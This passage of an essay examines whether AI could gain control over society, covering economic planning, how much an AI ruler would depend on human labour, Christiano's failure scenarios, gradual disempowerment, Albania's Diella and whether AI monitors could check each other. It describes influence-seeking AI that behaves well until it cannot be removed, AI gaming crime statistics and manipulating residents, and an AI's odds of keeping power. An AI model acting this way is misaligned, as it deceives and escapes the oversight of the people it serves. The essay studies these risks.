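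The debate contains two separate problems, computing a plan and knowing what to put into it. Computing is the easier one. Suppose every unit of steel requires 0.4 units of electricity, every unit of electricity requires 0.1 units of steel, and people want 100 units of each for other purposes. Then

steel = 0.1 × electricity + 100

electricity = 0.4 × steel + 100

and the answer is about 115 units of steel and 146 of electricity. A real economy has millions of products, but most of them use only a small number of others directly, which keeps the calculation manageable. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper in favour of planning, says that even opponents now accept that computation should not be an obstacle. It also calls the objection about knowledge "still very valid".

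If the steelworks really needs 0.5 units of electricity because its furnace is old, the plan leaves the country about 11 units short, and no amount of computing power will reveal the mistake. The furnace operator may know about it. But some of what the operator knows is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't explain it, such as how to recognise from the sound that something is wrong. They may also have a reason to lie. Soviet factory managers often understated what their factories could produce, because a good year led to a higher target the next year.

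A recent simulation shows how easy it is to assume this problem away. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a computer planner with a market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. The planner's average loss, a combined score for failures such as unmet needs and corruption, was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. Fernández Salguero warns against treating this as evidence that planning is better. The planner could use the full table of what each industry needs from the others, while the market's firms could not. In one typical simulated economy, about 41% of sectors had no firm at all. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero.

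### Has AI changed the debate?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn tacit knowledge into data, for example by learning from recordings of experts at work. It can also process far more information than any human manager. They say Walmart's headquarters can now know more from sales data about what a shop's customers want than a local shopkeeper would.

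They model a company with a headquarters and *N* local managers. When local knowledge can move to headquarters, and if the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

where

- *λ* is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the branches
- *K* is how many branches headquarters can process at once
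- *α* is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could get without headquarters

Suppose there are 100 branches and *α* = 0.2. If headquarters can process only ten, coordination must make effort about 12 times as valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If it can process all 100, the figure falls to about 1.2. Greater processing capacity alone can therefore change which arrangement is best.

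Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could also flow the other way. AI could give a restaurant owner the tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains that headquarters has, and the owner would then no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support conclusions about command economies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves accept that AI may do worse in rare situations with little data, and that people's unusual preferences may always be hard to learn. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu notes that if Hayek was right that some knowledge can't enter statistics, even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it.

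AI probably makes planning more feasible without making it as good as proponents hope. Sensors can measure a furnace's electricity use, but they can't easily reveal whether a worker would accept a longer commute for better pay, which the worker may not know until someone makes the offer. It isn't clear how far the classical argument applies to a superintelligence, which would fall somewhere between a human policymaker and a deity. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), which restates Mises's problem in formal logic, deals only with "flesh-and-blood" policymakers and doesn't model a planner with a deity's powers.

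The debate also matters less to a ruler than to a planner. An AI in power could let people keep trading and take a share of what they produced, as many dictators have done. If it did plan the economy, it would not have to do it well by the population's standards. The Soviet economy wasted a great deal and often left shops empty, but the Communist Party ruled for about seventy years and built thousands of nuclear weapons.

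### How much would the AI need people?

How wicked an AI's problems would be depends largely on how much it needed people. Three cases cover most of the possibilities.

| | Depends on human labour | Rules people without needing them | Replaces people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Too few or too clumsy to run industry | Can do all essential work, including repairs and security | Can do all essential work and build more robots |
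| Supply chains | Need human workers and experts | Work without people, but people live around them | Work without people, from mines to finished chips |
| Main difficulty | Keeping people working and honest | Preventing revolt and sabotage | Making and maintaining machines |
| What people can do | Strike, mislead, sabotage, rebel | Sabotage, rebel | Resist until the AI has removed them |

An AI that depended on human labour would face wicked problems every day. It would have to find out what workers knew, settle disputes that stopped production, and respond as people learned to evade its rules. It would also have to keep people alive, because its hardware wears out and it would need them to replace it. The processors that AI runs on last about five to seven years, according to an essay from AI Impacts. If the average lifetime is six years and a constant share fail each year, about 19% would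 still work after ten years without replacements. An AI could survive for a while on the remaining processors, but it would have less computing power every year.

Making new chips is especially hard without willing experts. The blogger dnhkng argues in *Silicon Leash* that a superintelligence that took over by force would lose the tacit knowledge in chip factories, and so would depend on human cooperation for at least a decade. The claim that nobody can extract such knowledge from unwilling people seems too strong. Stalin's government put engineers in prison laboratories, where Andrei Tupolev's team designed a successful bomber. But forced labour invites sabotage, and prisoners building V-2 rockets for Germany damaged them. Paying the experts would probably work better, though if there were only a few, they could charge a high price, like the supporters in the last row of the selectorate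 table.

An AI that ruled people without needing them would have fewer wicked problems. A strike would not threaten it, and it could ignore unemployment, bad schools and most disputes between its subjects. It would still have to stop people from destroying its power lines or organising in places it couldn't see, and they would keep adapting to whatever it did. It could reduce this problem by guarding its factories and leaving other regions alone. But if its goal required people to live in a particular way, it would have to govern them, and groups such as shopkeepers and parents would still disagree about policies such as a curfew.

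An AI that replaced people would mainly face engineering problems. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, interviewed in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing their own population without human labour. These systems could maintain and repair themselves even if a plague killed everyone. Building them would be extraordinarily hard, and AI Impacts says that current AI is nowhere close. But the problem would be fairly tame in Rittel and Webber's sense, because it is easy to check whether a factory produces working chips. An AI could also run factories without people for years before depending on those factories. The irreversible step would be removing the people, because the AI could then no longer ask a technician for unwritten knowledge that a repair turned out to require.

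A self-sufficient economy would also weaken Hayek's objection. The AI would decide for itself what to produce, and if all the systems running its machines shared its goals, they could report the machines' condition with no reason to lie. Some decisions would still have to be made locally, because signals take time to travel and a robot may need to react at once.

An AI that took power before it had such an economy would depend on people at first, and it would have to keep power through that period to reach either of the other two cases. Suppose it had a 10% chance of losing control in each year that it needed human labour. It would have about a 35% chance of keeping power through ten years of needing people, and about a 73% chance if it could build enough robots and chip plants to stop needing them after three. Progress in robotics could therefore help an AI keep power even if it never got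 better at governing people.

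## Could AI gain control because people hand it their hardest problems?

An AI could take power through a coup, a conquest or an occupation, but people might also give it power voluntarily, and wicked problems could be one reason they do. If nobody can show which crime policy is right, a city has little reason to prefer its own uncertain answer to one that an AI produces in a minute for a few pence. If the city then relied on the AI's answers, the AI would gain control without having solved the problem.

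Levine ends his 2026 essay by warning that people may hand their wicked problems to AI. He had asked ChatGPT and Claude whether AI could resolve such problems, and both implied that AI has no right to settle them. This does little to reassure Levine, because he thinks the models decline only as long as their makers want them to. He compares a language model to a market or a body of law, which also turns vast numbers of human inputs into answers that no single person could have worked out. He expects people to accept AI's answers to wicked problems because their own are not clearly better and the AI's are instant and cheap. People would then lose many jobs that involve making decisions, and the value of deciding for themselves.

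### Getting what you can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how this could end in a loss of control. He starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error can't be used to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it should help much more with goals that are easy to measure.

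One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 robberies a year and victims report half of them. The city lets an AI manage police patrols and the system for reporting crimes, and judges the AI by the number of recorded robberies.

| Measure | Actual robberies | Share reported | Recorded robberies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
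| More patrols on the worst streets | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| A long online form instead of a phone line | 1,000 | 35% | 350 |

An AI that kept whatever lowered the figure would choose the form, without intending to deceive anyone. This is Goodhart's law again, but with a much more thorough search for ways to lower the figure.

Optimizing a flawed proxy can still do some good. Suppose the AI chooses among 1,000 measures, each of which changes both real crime and reporting. The two effects are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 5 percentage points for real crime and 10 for reporting. The measure that looks best would cut recorded robberies by about 36%, of which about 7 points would be a real reduction. With a million measures, the figures would be about 54% and 11 points. Residents would be safer, but much less so than the mayor believed.

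The bell curves probably make the proxy look more reliable than it is at the extremes. An AI could reduce recorded robberies to zero by closing the reporting system, but no known measure prevents every robbery. If robbers noticed that victims had stopped going to the police, real crime might rise while the recorded figure fell.

The city would probably catch the trick with the form, for example by asking residents whether they had been robbed. Christiano expects people to correct such problems for a while by improving their proxies and banning obvious abuses. But the AI can also change residents' answers, by sending them reassuring messages or making it unpleasant to complain. Each correction makes the system more complicated, until people need AI to design the corrections and have to judge that AI by a proxy too. Eventually, millions of automated systems pursuing simple goals resist large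 reforms.

Christiano thinks there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and informed people could honestly disagree about whether life was improving. A country that stopped using these AI systems would fall behind the others.

In the second half of the post, Christiano also considers AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system seeking influence would have good reason to score well because people give more responsibility to systems that seem useful and harmless. It might behave perfectly until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or cyberattack could then set off a collapse, or military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happened. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems.

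### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever sought power. It holds that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so even a dictator has some reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second reason because we have never seen a society without it.

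AI could weaken it in at least three ways:

- Taxes. If AI does most of the work, the state gets most of its revenue from AI companies and, like the oil-rich governments described earlier, loses less by neglecting its citizens.
- Security. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order or side with a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons may remove that check, and could also help a state stop protests before they grow.
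- Law. If AI drafts and interprets the rules, they may become too complicated for people to use or challenge without AI.

The same could happen in the city that delegated its crime policy. At first, the city depends on officers who live there and on witnesses who choose to talk, so a neighbourhood that hates a curfew can make it unworkable by refusing to cooperate. Once cameras and drones do most of the police work, refusing has much less effect, though the neighbourhood can still vote against the mayor.

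Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, crime falls and services improve, but citizens have little influence over what the government does. In the severe one, people struggle to keep their basic freedom, or even to afford food and land that machines can use more profitably.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links through which a healthy institution might rescue a failing one can also spread the damage. For example, a rich company can lobby the state that is supposed to regulate it. A rescue may also just move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it prevents poverty, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. No part of society is safe from these problems, because companies, governments and individuals all have their own reasons to use more AI.

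This is an argument about incentives, with no estimate of how fast or how far the process would go. Some of its steps have precedents, such as oil states. But oil states still need human soldiers, so they are only a partial guide to a state that needs almost nobody.

### Why a loss of control might go unnoticed

If an AI designs a bridge badly, the bridge cracks and the city hires another engineer. A wicked problem has no final test, so a bad policy can look much like a good one for years. Suppose that after ten years of AI-run policing, robberies have fallen by a third, but fewer people go out at night and teenagers no longer spend time in the city centre. Some residents will call this a success, and others will say that people are afraid to be on the streets.

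It may be just as hard to notice that people have stopped making the decisions. A mayor who has to approve each of the AI's recommendations might approve all 500 in a year. The record would be the same whether she read them all carefully and agreed or stopped reading in March. If the problems were tame, obvious mistakes would force her to step in from time to time, which would keep her in practice, but with wicked problems she may never have firm grounds for saying that the AI is wrong.

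The city could mix some deliberately bad proposals in with the real ones and count how many she rejected, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans to test their staff. This would show whether she was paying attention, but not whether she was still forming her own view on proposals that sensible people disagree about.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that measuring disempowerment is difficult, partly because we lack an outside standard for how well a society serves its people. They suggest tracking signs such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how complex laws have become, and how much AI does in the courts and security services. These measures would show how much people had delegated to AI, but people with different values could still disagree about whether it was too much.

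### How much have governments delegated?

On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama unveiled Diella, an avatar of a woman in traditional dress, as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence, according to the European Union's institute for security studies (EUISS, 2025). Diella was to oversee public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025).

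Diella's ministerial title was much grander than its job. According to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a state agency had built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A decree of 19 September 2025 made Rama responsible for it. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril judged that the system was not really part of the government.

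Nearly a year later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described monitoring state purchases as a task Diella would eventually help with. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an announcement from the government's Media and Information Agency, likewise treats using AI in procurement as a target for the autumn of the following year. By November 2026, Diella had presented a new centralised purchasing system in a video, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, and Rama had announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella.

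At the time of Diella's first anniversary, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations are unproven, but they point to a weakness in the original promise. Even if a chatbot can't take bribes, the people who build it, choose its data and act on its output still can.

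The plan for Albania's parliament may matter more in the long run. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* describes 83 AI assistants, each serving one member of parliament. The government expected to have them working by the end of 2026. They are meant to record sessions, brief members on what they missed, help with EU law and suggest responses during debates. Although the assistants can't vote, they could influence many of the votes that members cast.

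Other governments have mostly used AI for drafting and advice. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and a councillor revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the British government tested an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The same year, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used AI for a second opinion, and critics objected. Officials could easily have discarded the AI's work in each case, so these examples are far from a loss of control, although the other councillors in Porto Alegre did not know that AI had written the ordinance.

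### Do people defer to AI advice?

How much people rely on algorithms depends partly on whether they have seen them fail. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even if it had outperformed a human forecaster. If seeing mistakes is what puts people off, that protection against bad advice is much weaker for wicked problems, where mistakes rarely become visible. The experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier fits this, since people who never learned the right answers found a bad AI adviser at least as persuasive as a good one.

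People also take moral advice from AI. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed people an answer from ChatGPT that argued for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then asked them whether the sacrifice was right. The answers influenced people's judgements even when they knew a chatbot had written them. Most participants said they would have reached the same view without the advice.

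Professionals can be more stubborn. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a computed risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the scores changed judges' decisions at first, but the judges then drifted back towards their old habits. The score was a crude number, though, whereas a modern AI can explain itself and answer objections. None of these studies followed people who had relied on a capable AI for years, which is the situation Levine and Christiano worry about.

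### Would people keep the decisions that matter most?

Contested decisions are often the ones people most want to make themselves. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. For example, a council might let an AI schedule rubbish collection but still insist on voting on a curfew.

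But a council can keep the vote while handing an AI most of the work that determines the result. The AI might choose which three options the councillors see, estimate their effects and write the summary that most of them read. Politicians may also want to hand over an unpopular choice to avoid the blame. And where people distrust their officials, as Rama's promise assumed, a machine that can't take bribes may look like an improvement. So this objection is a good reason to doubt that people will formally hand over their most contested decisions soon, but a weaker reason to think they will keep real control of those decisions.

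### Could political opposition reverse the process?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but, in Jedlička's view, leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, new political movements and revolt. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so Jedlička doubts that people everywhere would lose control in the same way.

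Governments have abandoned automated decisions before. In August 2020 an algorithm in England lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades teachers had predicted, and the government dropped it four days after the results came out. Many police forces tried software that predicted where crimes would happen, and some gave it up. Rehak notes that in some cases fewer than 1% of its predictions were accurate, and that some systems wrongly directed police towards black neighbourhoods.

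In these reversals, people could check the algorithm's output, which may not be possible with a wicked problem. Each student could compare the algorithm's grade with the teacher's, and the police could check whether a predicted crime had happened. If an AI recommends a balance between safety and freedom, its opponents have no such comparison to show the public. They would have to argue about values, which people can do, but that argument is less likely to end within four days.

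Opposition also works best while people are still needed. The Hollywood strike hurt the studios because they had no other writers. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and describes how early choices can become very hard to undo. In 1846, the British parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and railways built afterwards were bound by the decision. AI systems could become similarly hard to replace once other software, contracts and habits depended on them.

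Competition also makes limits on AI harder to keep. If a country that limits AI grew by 2% a year while its rivals grew by 4%, after about 36 years it would be half as rich relative to them as it was at the start. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to gain time at best unless countries agree on them.

Jedlička has shown that a smooth loss of human control is less likely than the simplest version of the story suggests. That doesn't make the future safe, and Jedlička doesn't claim it does. Before AI is capable of taking control, fear of it could cause serious conflict between people who depend on it for their living and people it has displaced.

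### Could AI systems keep each other in check?

The city could ask three AI systems from different companies to review each recommendation. If each one catches 90% of serious faults and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of the faults get past all three. But if all three overlook the same 5% of faults, about 5% get through, and a fourth system with the same blind spot wouldn't catch them. Systems trained on similar data and human ratings may well share blind spots, particularly for policies that sound good to raters but turn out badly.

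When the systems disagree about a wicked problem, the mayor has several plausible answers and no test for choosing between them. She might just pick the one that suits her. Still, the disagreement would be useful if it showed her that the question was open and that somebody had to take responsibility for it, which a single confident answer would hide.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking AI to an immune system. These attempts work only while the defenders know or understand something that the influence-seekers don't. If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, the defenders must also be AI systems, and the same training could make them seek influence too. In the discussion below the post, however, he says his median expectation is that people will align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even in the typical case of failure, he expects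 people to have AI helping to defend them against other AI for quite a long time.

In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that a half-controlled world would not last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, including the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. This is a strong reply where people can recognise the damage, but with wicked problems they would first have to agree that damage had occurred. The shopkeepers who liked the curfew, for example, might not want an AI to undo it.

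### When does delegation become takeover?

Delegation is a takeover only if people can't reverse it. How hard it would be to reverse depends on what they delegated.

| What the city has handed over | What it would take to get it back |
|---|---|
| Advice on crime policy | Officials stop asking for it |
| Decisions that the mayor can veto | The council changes the rules, and staff who still know the work take over |
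| Daily running of the police, after most of the staff have left | The city hires and trains new people, perhaps for years, while services suffer |
| Enforcement by automated machines | The machines have to obey an order to stop |

All known government uses of AI advisers like Diella belong in the first two rows. In the third row, people still have the right to withdraw but may not be willing to accept what they would lose by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people into this position. It isn't yet a takeover, because a determined public could accept the losses and withdraw. In the last row, people can no longer withdraw just by deciding to. Even then, one city could call on its national government for help. A full takeover would require the same to be true of the armed forces and economies of the most powerful countries.

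A city can find out roughly how much its police depend on AI by running them without it for a week every year. The result would be easier to judge than the crime policy itself, because it would be fairly clear whether the staff could still do the job. The drill would be much weaker evidence about whether the AI was seeking influence, since an AI that was would have good reason to step aside when asked for as long as people could still replace it. Armies would also find the drill harder than cities, because no country would want to switch off its automated defences for a week unless its rivals did the same.
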